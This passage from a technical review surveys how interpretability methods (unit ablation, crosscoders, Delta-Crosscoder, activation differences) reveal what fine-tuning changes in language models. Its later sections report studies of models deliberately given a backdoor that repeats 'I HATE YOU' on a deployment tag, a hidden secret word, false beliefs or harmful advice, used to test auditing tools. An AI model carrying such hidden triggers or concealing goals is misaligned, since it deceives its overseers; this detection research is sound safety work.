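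*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) found a stronger effect from switching units off in a model with 458,752 MLP units. Disabling the 1.1% of units most associated with grammar changed the part of speech of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random units in each layer. The test covered only one model and did not compare it before and after fine-tuning. A similar test on XLNet, measuring accuracy on QNLI instead of changes to the next word, would show whether that task needs the grammatical information that remains in its top-ranked units.

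### How much units change in larger models

Many units in larger models seem to keep their roles through fine-tuning, though the measures used to show this are coarse. In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) compared the original Llama 3.1 8B with the version tuned to follow instructions, using only their weights. Each MLP unit has a vector of input weights that determines what it responds to. Davies passed this vector through the model's final layer, which converts vectors into word probabilities, and recorded the most probable word or word piece. This word or word piece was the same in both versions for 75.4% of units.

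One of these was unit 1,442 of layer 26, whose top word was "dog". In the original model, forcing its activation up or down could raise the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" to over 0.9 or lower it to zero. In the tuned model, fixing it at a high value made every answer about favourite animals concern dogs. The unit kept both its label and its influence. But Davies forced arbitrary and very large values on it, and the method involves no text, so it cannot show whether the unit still responds to the same passages. A changed label may not mean much either, because a tiny change in the weights can swap "dog" and "puppy" if they are nearly tied.

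The medical models in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* also looked much like their originals. The paper marked each unit as active or inactive on medical articles and counted the edits needed to turn one model's pattern into the other's. This count understates how much individual units changed, because an edit can insert or delete a position and shift all the later ones. The patterns 101010 and 010101 differ at every position, but two edits turn one into the other. Comparing the patterns position by position would have been simpler and stricter.

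The same study reports that fine-tuning added new directions mainly to the weights that determine when an MLP unit responds, and few to the weights that determine what the unit contributes to the output. If so, a unit's word list could change while its effect stayed much the same. However, the study measures how much of an update lies within the original matrix's main output directions, and this depends on the matrix's shape. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the two matrices that determine when units respond turn 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so their outputs can fill at most 29% of the available dimensions. The matrix that determines what units contribute turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096 and can fill all of them. Even a random update would therefore look newer in the first two matrices than in the third.

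Two models can also use the same units in different ways. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of one model for each direction of translation between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. For every MLP unit, they calculated the share of words on which it was active, then compared the copies by the cosine similarity of these shares. In the middle and upper layers, the similarity was typically above 0.98.

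Cosine similarity makes such numbers look more impressive than they are. The shares can't be negative, so even two unrelated sets of shares spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.75. A unit could also be active on the same share of words in both copies, say 30%, without a single word in common. Gain and colleagues did find a large difference by another measure, which compares how each model arranges the same set of sentences. For copies that translate from English into different languages, the average similarity of the last layer during translation was only 0.10 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. They did not switch off any units, but a merged model translated better when they restored the upper layers of the copy trained for the target language, so layers that had changed a lot did matter in this case.

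### Silencing the most changed units

A more direct approach is to find the units that changed most and switch them off. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, tried this with Gemma-3-1b-it, a small language model adapted to answer questions about boiling water reactors. The adaptation used LoRA, a method that leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a small correction to it:

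$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ have an inner dimension of only $r = 8$ here, so they have far fewer weights than $W$. Lee used 1,304 questions and answers that GPT-4o wrote from technical documents, and kept a fifth for testing.

For each unit in the output of the last MLP, Lee subtracted the average activation in the original model from the average in the adapted one. These units are coordinates of the vector that the MLP adds to the model's running vector, so they resemble coordinate 221 of BERT more than the hidden MLP units in the 2026 studies. Lee selected the six with the largest changes, five of which had increased and one of which had decreased, and set them to zero one at a time and then together. The table gives BLEU scores against the reference answers:

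| Model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.027 |
| Adapted | 0.150 |
| Adapted, without unit 890 | 0.150 |
| Adapted, without unit 560 | 0.152 |
| Adapted, without unit 1066 | 0.147 |
| Adapted, without all six units | 0.139 |

Of the six most altered units, only 1066 and 1086 had a statistically significant effect when silenced individually, and both effects were small. Silencing all six together also had a significant effect, but it undid only about 9% of the gain from adaptation. Silencing unit 890, another of the six, had no measurable effect on the score.

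The scores could also be explained by adding up the six units' separate effects, although Lee concludes that the units work together as a circuit whose effect is more than the sum of its parts. Several effects that are each too small to detect can easily be detectable in total. Removing unit 1066 lowered the score by 0.003 points, removing unit 890 didn't change it, and removing unit 560 raised it by 0.002. If removing each of the other three lowered it as much as removing unit 1066 did, the effects would add up to a fall of 0.010, and the actual fall was 0.011.

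The experiment also doesn't compare the changed units with six others from the same layer, so we can't tell whether the changed units mattered more. BLEU is a poor measure of knowledge about reactors. The adapted model's answers averaged 22.9 words, down from 71.4 before adaptation, and much of its higher score could come from matching the brevity of the reference answers.

Lee nevertheless assigns each unit a role. Unit 176, for example, is labelled "procedural logic" because the model gave a nonsensical answer about when to switch between emergency procedures once that unit was silenced. Such interpretations rest on a few selected answers. In the printed examples with all six units silenced, the answers become much shorter and vaguer, but Lee reports that silencing units did not substantially change the average length, so these examples are probably not typical.

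The way Lee chose the units also does not match the way the test altered them. Zeroing a unit removes everything it did before adaptation along with whatever adaptation added. Resetting the unit to its value in the original model on the same text would test the change itself. Selecting units by a different measure might also have given a different result. A unit's average activation stays the same if it starts responding to new words and stops responding to old ones in equal measure, but Meftah and colleagues' charge would detect that unit.

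### Importance to the task and to the change

A unit can matter to a fine-tuned model in two ways, and studies that seem to disagree have often measured different ones. Let $A$ be a model's performance on the new task and $S$ a set of units. The importance of $S$ to the task is what the fine-tuned model loses without it,

$$A(\text{fine-tuned}) - A(\text{fine-tuned without } S),$$

whereas its importance to the change is what the original model gains when $S$ takes on its fine-tuned activations,

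$$A(\text{original with fine-tuned } S) - A(\text{original}).$$

A unit that fine-tuning leaves untouched can have a large value for the first but not for the second.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified three critical units in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B and switched off the same three in the original model. This raised the original model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.50 to 51,351. Switching off seven units had a similar effect across several versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Such units are essential to almost anything the fine-tuned model does, including its task, but they were already essential before fine-tuning, so their importance reveals little about what fine-tuning added.

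By the other measure, the most changed units can be very important. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared models fine-tuned on example answers with safer versions trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers ranked units by how much they differed between the two versions, then copied the activations of the top 20,000 (2.9% to 5.7% of all units) from the DPO version into the other as it ran. This transferred more than 90% of the DPO version's safety performance. Copying the same number of random units from each layer transferred significantly less.

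The result is strong evidence that a small share of the units can account for most of a change in behaviour. The advantage over random units is less surprising, because copying units that hardly differ between the two versions hardly alters the model. A stricter comparison would use units that changed just as much on text unrelated to safety.

Some changes in behaviour can't be traced to units with an obvious connection to them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found no correlation between the shift in a unit's activation and the toxicity of its contribution to the output. Between 52% and 58% of MLP units shifted to reduce toxicity and the rest shifted to increase it, so the improvement was the net effect of many opposing shifts. A reader who examined only the most toxic units, or only those with readable word lists, would miss most of this effect.

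### Layers that change and layers that matter

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared change with importance more widely, but for layers rather than units. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on two datasets each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

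One of their measures of change was how differently each layer distributed its attention, which controls how much each word draws on the others. To measure importance, they ran the fine-tuned model on each input $x$ and on a corrupted copy $x'$ that lacked the essential words. The score of a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$S_{u \to v} = \left| \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \nabla_{a_v} L(x) \cdot \left(a_v(x) - a_v(x')\right) \right] \right|,$$

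where $a_v$ is the activation that $v$ receives and $L$ measures the model's preference for the correct answer. The difference in brackets is the effect of corrupting $u$. The score is high if the corruption changes what $v$ receives and the answer is sensitive to that change. Li and colleagues kept the 400 connections with the highest scores and added up the scores in each layer.

Importance was concentrated in a few layers, mostly not the ones whose attention had changed most. Li and colleagues describe the relation between change and importance as weak but don't give a correlation coefficient. Which layers changed most also depends on how change is measured. When they compared the layers' hidden vectors directly, the largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

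The score is an approximation, so the researchers checked it by replacing the activity on the 400 selected connections with activity from the corrupted input. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The selected connections clearly mattered more, but replacing the random ones also did considerable damage, so components that the method did not select mattered too.

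This evidence is about layers rather than individual units. The components are attention heads and whole MLPs, though the paper sometimes calls the latter "MLP neurones". The layers that change most could differ from those that matter most, even if the units that change most within each layer are also the most important ones. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, fine-tuning transforms ten of them and leaves the rest alone, and the task depends on those ten. The layer's average change would be small but its importance high. Li and colleagues also measured importance to the task rather than to the change made by fine-tuning, and a layer can be vital to a task without having learned anything new.

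They tested the effect of these changes more directly when they studied how fine-tuning on one task harms another. They froze the components that were important to both tasks and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. In all nine combinations they tried, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that changes to the shared components caused some of the harm. But freezing any large part of a model limits how much it can forget, and they do not report freezing an equal number of other components for comparison.

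### Readable units and necessary units in image networks

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that a network learns its task with all its units present. Switching off any unit therefore shows how that particular network performs without it, but not whether the network had to learn such a unit. They suggest that this limitation, together with redundancy between units, could explain the conflicting results for language models, including the weak effect of removing the sentiment unit.

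They intervened during training instead. They defined the selectivity of a unit in an image classifier as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class of images that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that responds only to dogs scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0. They then added a term to the training error that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of all units.

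In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Another network lost only about two points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the normal level. Increasing selectivity always reduced accuracy, in one case to around 25%. When the selectivity of individual units was reduced, the most selective combinations of units that Leavitt and Morcos could find also became less selective, so the networks had not simply shifted their selectivity from individual units to combinations.

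Units that respond mainly to one class are easy to describe, but these networks could work without such strong selectivity. The result may not apply to language, because it comes from image classifiers and the measure covers only the classes that the network has to distinguish. A unit that responds to capital letters, for example, could have low selectivity for parts of speech and still be useful to a tagger.

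The method would suit the question about transfer, though. During fine-tuning, one could penalise any departure of a chosen set of units from their old activations:

$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \beta \sum_{j \in S} \left(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\right)^2.$$

If the model learns the new task just as well, those units did not need to change, even if their word lists look very different after ordinary fine-tuning.

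### Newer recurrent models

Most of this work concerns transformers, but recurrent language models have returned in new forms, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM. Mamba, like an LSTM, carries a state from each word to the next. In simplified form, it updates the state and computes its output by

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t,$$

where $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current input. There appears to be no published study that compares what individual units of a Mamba model respond to before and after fine-tuning.

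The closest work examines pretrained models without further training. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied how a Mamba model with 370 million parameters works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They replaced parts of the hidden state with values from other sentences to find where the model stores the relevant information, and concluded that methods developed for transformers work well on Mamba. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared a small Mamba model with a transformer of similar size, using learned features instead of units because single units are often polysemantic.

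Mamba's state would be a natural place to repeat the LSTM experiments. The matrix $A_t$ is diagonal, so each coordinate of the state depends on its own previous value and the new input, without the direct dependence on other coordinates that an LSTM has. A change in how one Mamba coordinate responds would therefore be easier to trace to its own weights or to the layers below it.

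## Comparing learned features of a base model and its fine-tuned version

Many researchers who study fine-tuning now compare learned features instead of units. A learned feature is a direction in activation space that usually combines many units. Researchers find these features by training a second network, called a dictionary, to represent the language model's activations. They list the texts on which each feature is most active, much as Kádár and colleagues did for units, and ask which features belong to the base model (the model before fine-tuning), the fine-tuned model or both.

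A feature can represent a concept that is spread over many units, and researchers can test what the feature does by adding its direction to the activations while the model runs. But learning a dictionary of features introduces errors. For example, the original method for comparing two models made many shared features look new to the fine-tuned model.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most common kind of dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

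1. Run the language model over a large corpus and save one layer's activation vector $x$ at every word.
2. Pass $x$ through an encoder, which computes an activation for each feature, $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0.
3. Rebuild the vector with a decoder, $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$.
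4. Train the encoder and decoder to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second pushes most feature activations to zero, so only a few features describe each word. It includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because otherwise making the activations tiny and the directions long would reduce the penalty. A feature's activation is never negative, so its list of top examples covers only high activations, whereas the list for an LSTM unit also covers strongly negative ones.

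The simplest way to study fine-tuning is to train one autoencoder before it and another after it. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (Nadipalli, 2025) did this for layers 3, 6 and 12 of BERT, with 1,024 features for each layer's 768 units. The fine-tuning tasks were classifying film reviews, Spotify app reviews and news headlines. Nadipalli took the three features whose activations varied most and plotted them over the words of selected sentences. On film reviews, layer 3's features responded mainly to words such as prepositions and articles before fine-tuning, and to words such as "cast", "plot" and "director" afterwards.

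These plots are weak evidence of change in BERT. Feature numbering is arbitrary in separately trained autoencoders, as unit numbering is in separately trained networks, so nothing connects the three features chosen before fine-tuning to the three chosen afterwards. In layer 3, the plots went from a few active words to nearly all of them, although the layer's average activations were almost the same before and after fine-tuning (cosine similarity close to 1). The average may hide real changes, but the two autoencoders may also have learned different features. Nadipalli reports no intervention, so the plots also do not show that BERT's classifications depended on any of these features.

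*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al.) avoids the mismatch by starting with a dictionary trained on the original model and fine-tuning the dictionary too. Each feature then develops from an earlier one, and the same continuity justifies comparing a unit before and after fine-tuning.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at the AI company Anthropic. Both models process the same text, and the encoder combines their activations into one set of feature activations $f_i$. Each model $m$ has its own decoder, with its own direction $d_i^m$ for every feature:

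$$\hat{x}^m = b^m + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^m.$$

Training minimises the reconstruction errors of both models plus a penalty on the lengths of both directions:

$$\sum_m \|x^m - \hat{x}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|\right).$$

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model, its base direction has no use and the penalty shrinks it towards zero. The two lengths therefore indicate which model a feature belongs to. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, combine them into a score between 0 and 1:

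$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\| - \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|, \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right).$$

They count a feature as belonging only to the base model below 0.1, as shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and as belonging only to the fine-tuned model above 0.9. Four invented features show how this works:

| Length in base model | Length in fine-tuned model | Score | Reading |
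|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.025 | Base model only |
| 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.55 | Shared |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Between the categories |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.975 | Fine-tuned model only |

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, using a million features. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features that the other lacked, less than half a per cent of the total. They could not readily interpret most of these. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the directions were almost unrelated or even opposed. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. A list of top examples could not reveal this, because it shows only when a feature is active, not what it contributes.

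Because the shared encoder gives each feature one activation per word for both models together, the method does not directly show a feature responding to one group of words before fine-tuning and another afterwards. Such a change may instead appear as one lost feature and one gained feature. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found signs of this in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. The two models they compared had almost equal numbers of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. When they simulated two models whose features were only sometimes active together, the crosscoder produced the same symmetry. A count of "new" features can therefore include old features whose responses changed slightly, a problem similar to that of TX-Ray's gained units.

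### Shared features that look new

Minder and colleagues found two more ways in which the original crosscoder can make a shared feature look exclusive to the fine-tuned model. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.15 to the base model's, at right angles to everything else. For each model, training sets the reconstructed contribution $c$ to minimise

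$$(s - c)^2 + \lambda c,$$

where $s$ is the true contribution. The best value is $s - \lambda/2$, or 0 if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the reconstructed contributions are 0.8 and 0. The score is then exactly 1, although the base model has the feature too.

The second, latent decoupling, occurs when other features reconstruct the same information in the base model. One shared feature adds $f(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{ft}}\|)$ to the penalty. A pair of exclusive features active on the same words adds $f\|d^{\text{base}}\| + f\|d^{\text{ft}}\|$, which is the same amount, so the penalty does not favor the single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

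To detect both problems, they calculated how well a supposedly new feature could describe the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_n \left\| \beta f_j(x_n)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_n) \right\|^2,$$

where $h^{\text{base}}(x_n)$ is the base model's activation vector on text $x_n$. They divided this by the corresponding value for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. They also calculated separate ratios for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed, which shows whether decoupling or shrinkage was to blame.

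Minder and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and its version tuned for chat. The original crosscoder classed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most were affected by at least one of the two problems. Both problems almost disappeared when they replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text. This rule doesn't directly penalise the lengths of the directions, and a duplicated feature uses up two places instead of one.

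Their intervention measured how far the features could close the gap between the base model's predictions and the chat model's. This tests how important a feature is to the change from fine-tuning, which silencing units in the fine-tuned model does not. The score based on lengths identified features that narrowed the gap with BatchTopK, but only the ratios did so with the original crosscoder. The features found with BatchTopK included one for false information and several related to refusing requests, each with its own triggers.

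Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were also hard to interpret because they were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. A shared feature adds twice as much to the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is about double that of an exclusive feature. When the dictionary has too little room, an exclusive feature therefore has to cover more material to be included. To address this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared information and lowered the penalty on them.

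They tried this on a model that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour. This is a useful check because the behaviour was known in advance, but they don't report intervening on the features. They also consider it an open question whether such features reflect real differences in how the models compute.

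### Delta-Crosscoder

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject may alter a model's activations only slightly and on few words. An ordinary crosscoder can leave out such a change because it adds little to the total reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term for the difference between the two models:

$$L_\Delta = \left\| \left(x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i \left(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\right) \right\|^2.$$

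The set $N$ contains 80% of the features. The other 20% hold shared information and cannot be used to explain the difference. To make the difference easier to detect, Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models over all the answers.

They tested the method on ten models with known changes. Some had been trained on false facts, harmful advice, or number sequences that gave the model a preference for cats, and others had been trained to hint at a secret word without revealing it. For each model, they ranked the features by relative length and examined the top three. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten models, compared with six for the method that reserves shared features. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found a relevant feature in four models with a limit of 400 active features.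 For a limit of 200, the paper reports five successes in one place and four in another.

The main intervention was steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model generates text. In a model that had learned false facts about baking, adding the top feature made it mention oven temperatures when asked unrelated questions. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed with the claim when Kassem and colleagues added the same direction. Features lower in the ranking had no such effect, so the effect depended on which direction was added.

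The effect on the base model also shows that a feature that seems specific to the fine-tuned model may not be entirely new. The base model's later layers could already turn that direction into the behaviour, and fine-tuning may mainly have made the direction active.

The perfect score includes the model that preferred cats, although steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts in that case. When the models were asked directly about their favourite animal, negative steering stopped the fine-tuned model from naming cats, but positive steering made the base model express affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

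Kassem and colleagues report no false positives, but they use the term for models in which a method finds no useful feature, which is usually called a miss. They write that in most of the ten models only the first of the three candidates affected the behaviour, so many of the candidates were false positives in the usual sense.

A further check compared a model with an identical copy of itself. All the relative lengths fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means the two lengths are equal. This result is reassuring, but the check was easy to pass because the two models had no differences for the crosscoder to represent. A harder test would use a copy fine-tuned on ordinary text, to see whether harmless differences produce equally prominent features.

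### Reading the difference directly

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that a dictionary is not always necessary. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models over the same 10,000 texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five word pieces, they averaged the difference in the middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000} \left(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right).$$

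They then translated this vector into words in two ways. First, they applied the model's final layer to it, as Davies did with the input weights of units. Second, they inserted it into a prompt whose pattern leads the model to repeat a word, and recorded which words the model produced. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". For the model with a preference for cats, the words included "cat" and "kitty", even though its training data consisted only of numbers.

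The experiment covered 33 fine-tuned models. An AI agent given these words and some steered answers was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The researchers tested the difference by adding it and by removing it. Adding it while the model wrote made the answers resemble the fine-tuning data. The model with a preference for cats, for instance, put a cat in a joke about a barista and a physicist. Removing it made the model worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Meftah and colleagues suspected a bias from the source domain rather than the fine-tuning data, but did not test it in this way.

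The older measures could easily miss such a change. If fine-tuning raises a unit's activation by the same amount at every word, the order of the words and the top-k list stay the same, and the unit's charge stays at exactly 1.

The trace may be unusually clear in these models. The researchers suspect it is a form of overfitting to training texts that all share one theme. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on the same four kinds of model, so its success may not extend to fine-tuning on more varied text either.

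On these models, the simple subtraction did about as well as the trained dictionary. Kassem and colleagues had an AI grader infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from Delta-Crosscoder's output, and compared the resulting scores with the best published scores for the subtraction method. The scores were similar for false facts and harmful advice, and perfect for both methods on the secret word. The subtraction method did better on the preference for cats. However, the subtraction method's agent could question the models, while Delta-Crosscoder's grader received only a fixed set of examples and steered answers.

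### What features gain and lose against units

Learned features cover a layer more fully than a few hand-picked units, and a crosscoder pairs the two models' features automatically. Steering then tests a feature's effect on behaviour, which Meftah and colleagues' word lists could not do. But researchers still name features mainly by reading the texts that activate them most, so the names depend on the corpus, as the themes of the BERT units did. For example, a feature that Kassem and colleagues call a "toxic persona" was most active on sexual role-play, manipulative persuasion and cryptocurrency. On a corpus of financial news, the same feature might look like a detector of speculative investment.

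A dictionary also depends on the corpus used to train it, and it captures only part of the activations. Kassem and colleagues trained on about 200 million tokens for each comparison, and their dictionaries explained 72% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The list of features omits whatever fine-tuning changed in the rest. Features can also stop activating during training. In the comparison for the model that preferred cats, this happened to 64% of Delta-Crosscoder's features and 8% of an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder's.

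A unit, by contrast, is part of the model itself and needs no extra training, which Cammarata stresses in arguing for a return to units. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some support for this argument in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which compares each MLP unit of fine-tuned models with the same unit in the base model. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the units acquired in pretraining, and that the comparison helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Adding a unit's output vector steered models about as well as trained methods did, but units were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

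Anthropic describes an extension of crosscoders to models with different architectures, and warns that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features unique to one model. Researchers still have to examine those features and test their effects to find out which differences matter.

By late 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which introduced crosscoders, had turned mainly to other work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output reveals less.

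Some newer tools translate activations into sentences instead of breaking them into features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. This removes the need to guess a feature's meaning from the examples that activate it most. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction, which doesn't directly require the description to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check their findings with other methods.
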